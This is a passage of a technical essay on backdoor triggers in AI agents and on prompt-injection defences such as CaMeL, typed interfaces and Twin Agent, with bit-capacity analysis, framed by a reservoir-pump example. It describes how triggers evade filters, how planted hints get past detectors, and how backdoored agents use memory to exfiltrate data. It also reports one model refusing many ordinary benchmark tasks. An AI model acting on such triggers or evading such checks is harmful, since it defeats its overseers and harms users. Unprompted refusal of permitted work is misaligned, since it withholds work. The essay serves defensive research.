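A trigger can also be a property of the whole input. In Kim and Lee's fourth attack, the attacker has GPT-4o rewrite an instruction, and the backdoored model reacts to GPT-4o's writing style. If the neighbour used GPT-4o to paraphrase the agent's letters, she would add the trigger to each one. She should therefore test the agent with the same rewriter it will use at the pump.

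A writing style makes a poor hidden trigger, because ordinary text may happen to share it. Kim and Lee trained a version of Llama2-7B to refuse instructions written in GPT-4o's style. It answered only 16.5% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 57.8% for a clean model, probably because it had learned to refuse far too often. Anyone who tested it on a few dozen ordinary instructions would notice something wrong.

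A voice can be a more selective trigger. If the pump agent took phone calls, its owner could make his own voice the trigger and set it off with an ordinary call. In their main experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained speech models to replace the transcript with a fixed phrase whenever the chosen actor spoke. They needed only two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with 18 minutes of synthetic speech. Whisper-medium produced the phrase for 90.2% of new recordings of the actor and 1.7% of recordings of other people. Parakeet, a speech recogniser from NVIDIA, produced it for 97.0% and 0%, respectively.

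Ordinary sound degradation did little to stop it. Background noise lowered the rate on Whisper-medium to 81.4%, and a moderate echo to 83.5%. Restricting the sound to the frequency range of a telephone line lowered it to 53.2% on average, but the results of the three training runs varied too much for the average to be informative.

Voice anonymization was far more effective at first. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods on backdoors tied to two other actors, which had worked 42% to 66% of the time on unaltered speech. Shifting the frequencies that make a voice recognisable, while keeping its rhythm and intonation, reduced this to between 3.4% and 12.9%. Transcribing the speech and generating a new recording in a different voice reduced it to almost zero. These figures don't include the extra transcription errors that anonymization may cause in ordinary use.

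When the attacker prepared for the defence by including anonymized recordings in the training data, success rates rose to between 52.6% and 99.1%. In seven of the eight combinations of actor, speech model and method, the new backdoor worked better on anonymized speech than the original had on normal speech. The adapted models may have learned to detect remaining traces of the speaker, or to react to anonymized speech in general.

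The owner of the pump agent would probably know which rewriter the neighbour planned to use, since the two sides have to agree on it. Tests against attackers who haven't prepared for a defence are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against him. Preparing doesn't help him against a fixed list of N forms, because the agent receives one of those forms however he trains it.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

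Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper analyses smoothing, a provable defence for numerical inputs. The user adds random noise to several copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the answers. If the owner changes a reading from *x* to *x′*, and the change is much smaller than the noise, the noisy copies of *x* and *x′* cover almost the same range. The averaged answers will then be almost the same, however maliciously he designed the model.

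For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and answers between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most

2Φ(d/2σ) − 1,

where *d* is the distance between *x* and x′, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. A change one tenth the size of σ can move the average by at most 0.04. A change of σ can move it by up to 0.38, and a change of 4σ by up to 0.95. If the neighbour adds noise of 1 centimetre to the water level, she is well protected against an owner who alters it by a millimetre, but not against one who alters it by 4 centimetres.

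Small changes also add up when an input contains many numbers. To hide a 128-bit key in the lowest bits of a photograph, the owner must change about 64 colour values by one level each, a total distance of √64 = 8. To keep the effect below 0.04, the neighbour would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 80 levels to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Much weaker noise would scramble a key that depends on exact lowest bits. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the owner can use error-correcting codes to build a signature backdoor that survives the noise, as long as his changes are much larger than the noise's standard deviation.

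More noise also makes the answers less accurate. The 2022 paper proves that the loss of accuracy is limited if the right answers change smoothly with the input. A pumping rate that rises gradually with the water level meets this condition, but a rule that switches the pump off at exactly 2 metres doesn't.

Smoothing also can't correct a model that is wrong over a whole region. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note that a malicious trainer can choose an input and corrupt the model's answers to everything near it. The owner could make the agent pump too much whenever the level is between 2.2 and 2.4 metres in week 32. With only a centimetre of noise, almost every noisy copy of a 2.3-metre reading falls in this range, so the average is wrong too. Because such a region is a tiny part of all possible inputs, the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

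### Asking about random related inputs

The 2024 paper offers a different defence, which removes the effect of a backdoor without finding it. The user asks the model random questions related to the one they want answered, but never that question itself, and works out the answer from the replies.

The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n*, where numbers wrap around after *n* − 1 as a clock does after twelve. Suppose it gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. The *u* cancels out, leaving *x* + *y*.

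With *n* = 100, for instance, 37 + 85 should give 22. If *u* is 50, the program calculates 37 + 50 = 87, then 85 − 50 = 35, and finally 87 + 35 = 22. It never receives 37 + 85 as an input, so an error planted for that input has no effect. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right at least 99% of the time.

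Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose right answers come close to one of three kinds of function:

- **Linear functions.** The user draws a random line through the input in question and picks two points on it, in such a way that each point on its own is a completely random input. The model's answers at these points determine a straight line, which gives an estimate for the original input. The user repeats this and takes the median.
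- **Polynomials of degree *d*.** The method is the same, but it needs d + 1 points on each line.
- **Some functions of yes/no inputs.** These include functions that depend on only a few of the inputs, and shallow decision trees. The user queries the model to find out which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data and builds a clean model.

The method works because the model has to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a sample of correct answers. The backdoor can therefore affect only a small share of inputs, and random questions will usually miss them. The user doesn't need to see the weights, and the owner can't defeat the method by hiding the backdoor better. Goldwasser and colleagues also call their approach canonicalization, but they standardise the model's answers, whereas the neighbour's rewriter standardises its inputs.

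Rewriting the inputs makes the output less precise. For a linear function of *n* inputs, the basic method guarantees an error below δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. Suppose the best pumping rate depends linearly on ten measurements, and the neighbour wants it to within 1% of the pump's full rate. The model must then be accurate to within 0.005% on almost all inputs. If the right answers contain only harmless random noise, a better method makes the error grow in proportion to about n⁰·⁹ instead of *n*. For polynomials of degree *d*, the error grows on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is 1,600 times a constant for ten inputs and degree 2.

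A function of ten measurements is also simple enough for the neighbour to fit from her own data, without the owner's model. The method saves more work when there are many inputs, but it always requires her to know in advance what kind of function gives the right answers. Nobody has shown that good replies to letters follow any of these patterns. It isn't even clear how to generate random related letters whose replies would determine the reply to this one.

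### Triggers in the meaning

A perfect rewriter changes an input's wording but keeps its meaning, so it also keeps any trigger that consists of meaning. The owner could train his agent to break the quota when someone offers exactly 57% of a week's water for week 41, then get a friendly farmer to make that offer. The rewriter would pass on the amount and the week unchanged, because the agent needs both to trade water.

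The tax example in the 2024 paper includes a backdoor of this kind. Besides selling special spellings of addresses, the dishonest firm could build in a secret list of favoured people whose returns the model always accepts. Standardising addresses stops the sale of spellings, but the list still works. The authority could withhold names and addresses, but the model might still identify someone from an unusual combination of income and deductions, which it needs to detect fraud. Zhang and Pei's triggers, made of terms that users in a field naturally type together, could survive for the same reason.

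To block a trigger like this, the rewriter would have to merge it with some other form. If the two forms call for different actions, the agent will get at least one of them wrong. The average loss is at least the probability of the rarer form times the loss from the smaller mistake. For an offer that arrives once in a thousand weeks, where a mistake loses 500 litres, this can be as little as half a litre a week. Performance on the task must therefore drop, but the drop may be very small. The main exception is rare news that matters a great deal, such as a crack in the dam.

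If the owner knows about the merging beforehand, he can still choose a trigger that survives it. For example, if the rewriter rounds every offer to the nearest tenth of the quota, he can choose 60% as his trigger instead of 57%. The neighbour's only gain is that a shorter list of offers takes less time to test.

Experiments with paraphrasing give less support to the idea that rewriting removes wording and keeps meaning. In the diffusion study, the emoji nearly always survived paraphrasing, although the questions didn't need it, and the quality of ordinary answers fell. A fall in performance therefore doesn't show that a paraphraser has removed a trigger.

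If inputs are rewritten into forms from a fixed list, testing every form can reveal triggers in the meaning. At one second per answer, a single machine can test all 65,536 possible letters in about 18 hours. If the agent sees two letters at once, there are 2³² combinations, and testing them all at the same rate would take 136 years.

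## Passing only typed values or short messages

A fixed list of forms limits what the pump agent can observe. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the same kind of limit on the output of an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They assume a worst case in which escaping human control would earn the oracle the highest possible reward and at least one answer would lead its users to release it. A low-bandwidth oracle can therefore choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, the only answers are "yes" and "no".

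For broader questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The neighbour can apply this rule to inputs, where the dangerous message is a trigger key. The oracle's designers have to guess the length because they can't try every message on a person to see which ones persuade, but she can try every short message on the agent. Her limit is therefore the longest message length she can test exhaustively, which is about 30 bits for a language model.

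Messages that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the designers trust any answer of up to 5 bits, but their question needs a 10-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe answers, but together they could produce 1,024 messages that nobody has judged. If both oracles gain from an escape, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question this way only if the designers can check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second.

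The same thing can happen at the pump. The neighbour could test two 20-bit messages separately, but together they make 40 bits if the agent sees both at once or remembers the first when the second arrives. She therefore has to limit the total number of bits as well as the length of each message.

### A reader that cannot act

Several recent designs try to stop prompt injection by limiting what an agent observes. They split the agent into one model that reads untrusted material and another that acts, and they differ in what the first model may pass to the second.

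In the strictest design, the model that can use tools receives none of the content the agent reads. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads emails and web pages but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, moves data between them. If the user requests a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarize $VAR1, and the controller stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller show $VAR2 to the user.

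A trigger in the email can't reach the privileged model, which never sees the email or the summary. But if the controller also reports whether each step succeeded, each report passes one bit to the privileged model, and a dishonest model reading the email could control that bit by failing on purpose.

A pump agent built this way could forward the neighbour's letter to its owner, but it couldn't decide whether to accept her offer. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in capability on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software projects. An ordinary agent running on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs. When a quarantined model read the reports and could pass nothing to the acting model, the acting model fixed 0%, because it had no information about which bug to fix.

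Willison calls the design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. His one exception to the ban on communication lets the quarantined model sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, provided the controller checks the result before passing it on. Later designs build on this exception, which again relies on a fixed list.

### A plan written in advance

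In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out another flaw in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the planted text.

The researchers' answer was CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains with a similar example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. The program might fetch the last email, have a quarantined model extract an address from it, and send a reminder to that address. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before it sends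 anything, it checks a rule such as "send only to trusted addresses". If the address came from an email and isn't on the trusted list, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

This could help the neighbour because a program is much easier to read than a set of weights. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can inspect and approve such plans before they run. The plans average about 52 lines for AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. For tasks that involve clicking through ordinary computer programs, they average 213 lines with 40 branches, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. An approver could miss something in a plan that long.

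Outside data still decides which branch the program takes. In Foerster and colleagues' design, a reader reports what is on the screen, and a second model answers a yes/no question about the report, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. Each answer carries one bit, so forty questions in a row could select any of 2⁴⁰ routes, though all of them would be in the program for the neighbour to read. Foerster and colleagues call the abuse of these choices branch steering. If the pump's plan includes emptying the reservoir when the dam cracks, a false report of a crack is enough to make the pump empty it.

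Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that such attacks worked 89.5% of the time against a plain plan-first agent. Their system, COBRA, blocked every attack in the same benchmark. It sets limits on each branch in advance, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may send, and ordinary programs enforce them. A program at the pump could enforce a quota in the same way, and a backdoor in the agent would hardly matter. But Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can't judge the meaning of free text, so they wouldn't enforce a promise to negotiate honestly.

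### What planning blind costs

On AgentDojo, Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of 61.9% for an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.9% for CaMeL with the same model. They allowed CaMeL 3 attempts at each plan instead of the usual 10 to save computing time, but put the original result at only about 35%. This loss is much larger than suggested by *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents.

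Capability falls similarly on tasks that involve using a computer screen. Foerster and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a planner that couldn't see the screen. With up to five attempts at each task, the agent completed 57% of the 109 tasks that the undefended model had completed. It completed 28% on the first attempt. The defence also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested newer models with and without the restriction, allowing up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks. Success fell from 51.0% to 38.8% with Sonnet 5 and from 42.1% to 25.5% with Kimi K2.5. Sonnet 5's success fell most on spreadsheets, from 74% to 30%, but rose from 61% to 78% in the code editor VS Code. Spreadsheet tasks may depend more on what is already on the screen. UI-TARS, a small model, improved from 23.5% to 36.8%, but its defended version used GPT-5 as the planner, so the comparison doesn't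 isolate the effect of the restriction.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL can fail when one agent delegates work to others, even if every agent uses it. In one test, a planted instruction in a database reached a coordinating agent as untrusted data. The coordinator included that data in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed private records to the attacker. The paper's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and stops outside data from entering the instructions.

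The table gives success rates with no defence, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL. AssetOpsBench consists of questions about industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: none → CaMeL → multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: none → CaMeL → multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% → 67.9% | 91.1% → 84.4% → 84.4% |
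| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% → 79.5% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% → 48.2% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% → 50.9% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% → 26.8% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

The figures for Fable 5 on MultiAgentDojo exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused to do even without an attack, possibly because it recognised the benchmark. Including them lowers its success rate from 69.1% to 52.6%. The average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

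The two strongest models lost between 7 and 21 percentage points under multi-CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost between 25 and 54. Better planners seem to anticipate more possible outcomes, so these losses may continue to shrink. Most failures occurred because a tool returned a result that required a step missing from the plan. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. A pump agent could fail similarly by using last week's water level when this week's was missing.

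Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe two leaks in CaMeL that matter for triggers. The first is that its interpreter can fail to track information that passes through a conditional. If a program sets a variable to 1 when a letter contains a certain word and leaves it at 0 otherwise, the variable holds one bit from the letter, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted. Repeating this 128 times would copy a whole 128-bit key. The second leak comes from retries, because telling the planner that its program failed reveals something about the data. With 10 attempts, the number of failures can take 11 values, or about 3.5 bits, and detailed error messages would reveal more.

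### Numbers and choices from a list

A typed interface lets the acting model respond to new information without reading free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model that reads the text may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can spell out an instruction. The paper compares agents with and without this restriction on three tasks.

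The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a request. Its reader scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The acting model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email, and its reader turns the other person's replies into a list of time slots. The third agent fixes bugs from SWE-bench. Its reader picks a category of bug from a list, estimates the size of the fix and lists the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

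| Task | Model | Success, undefended → typed | Attack success, undefended → typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no measurable performance, probably because a few scores or time slots contain nearly everything an agent needs from a review or a reply. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports, where a user may describe what they expected and what happened instead. They also tried several designs before deciding what the bug-fixing reader should report, so an agent with a newly built interface for another task might lose more performance at first.

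An offer of water is more like a calendar reply than a bug report, so the neighbour's letters can probably pass through a typed interface with little loss, unless she proposes a kind of bargain that the form doesn't cover.

### A hint of a hundred characters

Hu and colleagues use free text but keep it short. Their Twin Agent has a Safe Agent, which takes actions without seeing untrusted material, and an Explore Agent, which can't act. The Explore Agent sees everything, including what the Safe Agent has done so far. At each step, the Explore Agent works out what it would do next, and if the Safe Agent lacks a fact needed to do the same, it sends that fact as a hint. A program truncates or blocks hints over the length limit, and a detector blocks any that look like attacks.

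The messages can be short because the two agents already share most of their information. The Explore Agent only has to supply the detail that matters for the next command, not a summary of the whole bug report.

With hints of up to 100 characters, the Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the SWE-bench bugs, compared with 61.2% for the undefended agent, a difference of about three bugs. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, it completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% undefended. On a third benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, its success rate stayed at 95.0% with GPT-5.2 and fell from 96.7% to 93.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

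On AgentDojo tasks involving the messaging service Slack, success fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a large loss that isn't visible in the benchmark's average. Success rose from 40.0% to 55.0% on travel tasks and from 43.8% to 56.2% on banking tasks. Slack tasks often require passing on what somebody wrote, which may not fit in 200 characters. Each of these groups has only 16 to 21 tasks, so some of the changes may be chance, but the limit may still suit some jobs badly.

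Hu and colleagues also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters on a sample of 20 bugs. Longer hints let the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful. At 50 and 100 characters, the Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

They then attacked the system with hints they had optimised to make the Safe Agent delete a file or write a secret code. They put instructions in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word, and it did so every time. The detector blocked most of these hints, but at least one got through on 57 of the 232 bugs. The Safe Agent carried out the harmful action on 11 bugs, or 4.7% of all 232. They reran each of the 11 successful attacks five times, and none worked again.

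The design therefore depends on the Safe Agent's resistance to short attacks. It usually takes a long text to persuade current models to do something harmful, and Hu and colleagues set the length limit with that in mind. But a trigger key doesn't have to persuade the model, because the owner has already trained the model to react to it. In the Twin Agent, the owner would only have to get the key copied into a hint. The detector looks for instructions, so it would be unlikely to block a key hidden in an ordinary remark about the water level.

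### What the messages could hold

A channel with N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, stresses that this limit holds no matter what the sender has read. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the limit for a typed interface as log₂(D + 1) bits per message, where D is the number of allowed values and the added 1 can stand for a rejected message. The neighbour can use this rule to check whether each design would keep out a key.

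A keyboard produces 95 printable characters, including the space, so each character of a hint can hold log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits. A 100-character hint can hold 657 bits, enough for five 128-bit keys, and a single key needs only 20 characters. If the hint has to read as natural English, it holds about one bit per character, or about 100 bits in total. That is less than a full key but far more than the neighbour can test. To keep a hint of arbitrary characters under 30 bits, she would have to limit it to four characters.

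Jacob and colleagues' calendar has seven days with nine one-hour slots each, 63 in total, so naming one slot takes 6 bits. A list of ten different slots holds about 59 bits if the reader chooses their order, but only 37 if a program sorts them, because the order then carries no information. The reader also chooses the list's length, and a list of all 63 slots in any order could hold 290 bits. Three suggested times are usually enough to arrange a meeting, and a sorted list of at most three slots holds about 15 bits. The neighbour could test all 41,728 such lists in 12 hours.

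In the shopping example, combining the scores reduces how much information can reach the acting model. Each review has two scores from 0 to 10, which together hold 6.9 bits, so 20 reviews could hold 138 bits, more than a key contains. The acting model sees only the two medians and the number of reviews, which together hold about 13 bits.

The bug-fixing reader chooses from 52 categories of bug and three sizes of fix, which takes 7.3 bits. For each suspicious piece of code, it gives a file, one of eight roles, a first line and a last line. In a project with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, that takes 34 bits, so four pieces take 136. A planner, which sees these values but not the bug report, then proposes three plans in ordinary language. The plans can be any length without letting in more of the report. A judge that has seen the report picks one, which adds 1.6 bits and brings the total to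 about 145.

This count is right only if a program rejects line numbers beyond the end of the file. Jacob and colleagues allow any whole or decimal number, since no number can express an instruction. But a 39-digit whole number can hold a 128-bit key, and so can a decimal with enough digits. A designer who wants to keep out keys therefore has to give every number a range and a step size.

| Interface tested | Most it can hold per message | Success, undefended → restricted | Can the neighbour test every message? |
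|---|---|---|---|
| No communication, bug fixing | 0 bits | 61.2% → 0% | Yes |
| Median scores for up to 20 reviews | 13 bits | 21.8% → 22.4% | Yes |
| Typed bug report, four pieces of code | 145 bits | 68.3% → 45.0% | No |
| Calendar list of any length and order | 290 bits | 90.0% → 91.0% | No |
| 100-character hint, bug fixing | 657 bits | 61.2% → 62.5% | No |
| 200-character hint, office tasks | 1,314 bits | 61.9% → 62.9% | No |

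The Twin Agent's success therefore doesn't show that an agent can fix bugs through a channel narrow enough to test. Even at the shortest limit Hu and colleagues tried, 50 characters, a message can hold 328 bits. The neighbour would need results for channels of 0 to 30 bits, and none of these experiments covers that range for bug fixing. The typed bug report suggests that the loss would be large, since it lost a third of the successes even though it had room for a whole key. But an agent might fix more bugs with fewer bits if the values were better chosen.

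The table also covers only the channel each design restricts. The shopping agent still reads the seller's product description, the calendar agent reads its user's calendar, and the Safe Agent can read the whole code repository. All the designs let the acting model or planner read the user's request. This makes sense when the user is the victim of the attack, but at the pump the user is the owner, who could put a key in his own request or calendar. The neighbour would have to restrict those inputs too, or fix their contents before she tests the agent. The measured losses don't include any capability the agent would lose as a result.

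### Whose model does the reading

Peters-Gill and colleagues use the same language model to plan and to read in all their tests. This is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider, but the owner's model must not read or rewrite the neighbour's letters.

A dishonest reader could turn a long trigger into a short one. The smallest ML-DSA signature has 19,360 bits, far too many for a 100-character hint. But the reader could find the signature in a series of news items, check it and put a 20-character key in the hint. The owner would then have an escape clause that nobody could copy from the news, even though the acting model never saw the signature. So the neighbour can't rely on the hint's length limit to keep out long triggers unless she trusts the reader.

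The reader matters less if she has tested the agent on every message that the interface allows. But suppose the promise lets the agent pump as much as it needs to if the dam cracks. The agent would pass every test, because exceeding the quota after a crack would not break the promise. The reader could then release it from the quota by sending one false bit that reports a crack.

The defender needs a trusted reader whenever the interface allows too many possible values or messages to test, or the guarantee depends on what the reader reports.

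Even an honest reader can follow instructions hidden in what it reads, as the Explore Agent did when it copied every planted hint. The owner could arrange for a letter that tells the neighbour's own reader to pass on a certain string. With a typed interface, an ordinary program would reject the string, but the owner could still use the letter to trick the reader into choosing the wrong value from the list.

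A second reader may not catch this. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the web page's code and asking a separate model to confirm what the first had seen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie banner got past the code check in one common format, and the second model couldn't reliably tell fake banners from real ones without also rejecting harmless pages. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past both checks. For an exception as important as a cracked dam, the neighbour would do better to rely on a sensor she controls.

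## Adding up bits over time and memory

The pump agent's readings of the water level and the forecast hold 7 bits, few enough for the neighbour to test every combination. But the agent gets new readings every day, and if it remembers the old ones, the owner can send it a key a few bits at a time. An agent that observes one bit per step and forgets nothing can receive a 128-bit key in 128 steps. An owner who sent one bit a day from 1 April would finish on 6 August, early enough to ruin the neighbour's crop.

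If an agent can observe N different things at each step, it can have Nᵀ different histories after T steps. It has therefore taken in at most

T × log₂ N bits,

which is the number of bits per step times the number of steps since the last complete reset of its memory. Resets help because an agent that has lost the first half of a key can't use the second half. The neighbour's testing limit (30 bits for a language model, 40 for a fast controller) applies to this total rather than to each step, for the same reason as with the two oracles.

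| Agent | Bits per step | Steps between resets | Total bits | Steps needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, hints of 100 characters | 657 | 40 | 26,280 | 1 |
| Coding agent, hints of "yes", "no" or nothing | 1.6 | 40 | 63 | 81 |
| Coding agent, always "yes" or "no" | 1 | 40 | 40 | 128 |
| Reservoir agent, level and forecast | 7 | 7 days | 49 | 19 |
| Reservoir agent, all five inputs in short form | 27 | 7 days | 189 | 5 |
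| Reservoir agent, one bit a week | 1 | 26 weeks | 26 | 128 |

A coding agent that takes 40 hints exceeds a 30-bit limit even if every hint is a single yes or no. If the sender can also stay silent, silence is a third possible message, and the total rises from 40 bits to 63. The reservoir agent can stay within the limit for half a year because it needs less information. By the data-rate theorem, one bit a week can be enough to control the unstable reservoir described earlier, which adds up to 26 bits over that time.

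Testing an agent with a memory also takes longer, because the neighbour has to try sequences of observations. Thirty one-bit steps give 2³⁰ sequences. If she saves the agent's state after each step and branches from there, she needs about 2³¹ answers, twice as many as for a single 30-bit observation. On a thousand machines at one second per answer, that takes 25 days.

### Triggers that arrive in pieces

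Researchers have already built backdoors that need several inputs. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simulated online shop to buy the most expensive item if three triggers appeared in the right order. One was in the customer's request and the others were in pages the agent opened later. With the full sequence, four text models took the attacker's action 95% to 100% of the time at each step, but they did so in at most 4% of cases when triggers were missing or out of order. For a fifth model, which also reads images, the paper gives two conflicting success rates for the last step, 75% and 100%.

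A neighbour who tried each observation on a freshly started agent would almost certainly miss a trigger like this. Good performance wouldn't reassure her either. One of the shopping agents succeeded on 38% of ordinary tasks before further training, 56% after training on clean examples and 68% after training that included the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues attribute such gains to the poisoned examples, which also taught agents to recover from unexpected pages. But two general-purpose models gained more from clean training.

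A trigger can also have no effect until it has appeared many times. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a counting module to BERT, an older language model, and used it to classify short texts. The backdoor had almost no effect on the first 500 triggered inputs, with only a few successes after the 400th. After the 500th, it worked 98.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on ordinary texts was less than one percentage point below that of a clean model. Reloading the model resets the count to zero, so regular restarts would keep the backdoor from activating, but someone who restarted the model before every test would never see it. Ding and colleagues concede that a person who examined the network's structure might find the module.

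Restarting an agent doesn't help if it keeps notes. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory store that carried over between sessions, though each session began with an empty conversation. A trigger appeared once, in the first session. The agents then recorded their progress in the store, waited for sessions with the right tools, collected private data in one and sent it out in another. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters completed the five-session sequence in 72% to 95% of trials. Without the trigger, they attempted the final step in less than 1% of trials.

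The owner of the pump would train his agent to use its memory this way, but even an honest agent can store something harmful. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks in which a document or web page leads an assistant to save a false fact about its user, which can resurface in several later conversations. So the neighbour has to count whatever the agent retrieves from memory as an input, even if it passed a filter before it was stored.

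### The agent's own words as a trigger

Input filters usually check what other people send. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) avoided these filters by using a word in the model's own reply as the trigger. A harmless first question led the model to use the word, and the backdoor then made it comply with a harmful second request that contained no trigger. Across four models, the attack worked 84% to 100% of the time once the word had appeared. When the first exchange was ordinary, the models refused 96% to 100% of harmful requests.

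The attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time against ONION, the filter that deletes out-of-place words, and 71% to 100% of the time against back-translation. It needs the model to see its earlier reply, so it can't work where each request is processed separately, as Zhang and colleagues note. They tested only conversations of two turns (a turn is one message and the model's reply), and the trigger might weaken over a longer gap.

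If the agent makes no random choices, its replies follow entirely from its earlier inputs, so showing them to it again adds nothing to the bit count. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an owner who supplies the random numbers could make the agent write a key to itself in about 128 characters of ordinary English. The neighbour can prevent this by fixing the random numbers before she tests the agent, or by requiring it to always choose the most likely word.

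The agent's output can also carry information past a reset. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, call this implicit memory. A model hides a few bits in text it writes and recovers them when that text comes back in a later, supposedly unrelated session. They showed that prompting or further training can make current models do this, and built backdoors that activate only after several conditions are met in different sessions. Stripping invisible characters removes the simplest codes. Codes in the structure or meaning of a text are more likely to survive paraphrasing, but are harder for a model to use reliably.

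The neighbour therefore has to treat the agent's own output as an input whenever it returns. If she quotes the agent's last letter in her answer, the quotation should go through the same rewriter as the rest of her answer, which lets through at most 16 bits in total. This is much harder with a coding agent, because its output is the code it has to read next time. An automatic formatter can standardise the spacing but leaves variable names and the order of functions, which could easily hold a key.

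### Counting turns and tokens

Even if every message is rewritten, the agent can still tell how long the conversation has lasted. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave normally for eight turns and give a fixed reply from the ninth onwards, whatever the user wrote. The models gave that reply on 98.1% of the later turns and almost never on the earlier ones. ONION and back-translation, two defences that alter the input text, made little difference because there was no trigger text to remove.

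Chat systems mark where each message begins and ends, and the models had learned to count these marks. Replacing them with an unfamiliar format cut the success rate to below 5%, but it also lowered clean models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 47.4%. This is one of the few measurements of the capability lost by removing a trigger channel. The loss is probably larger than necessary, because the models had never been trained to read the new format. If the designer started a new conversation for each decision, every turn would be the first and the format could stay the same, but the agent would lose access to the earlier conversation.

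Length alone can also be a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained four models to give the attacker's answer to texts of a certain length, with success rates of 97% to 100%. In another experiment, a backdoored assistant tried to email the user's conversation to an attacker once the conversation grew long enough. The assistant did this in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 78% above 700, though the last figure comes from only 32 trials.

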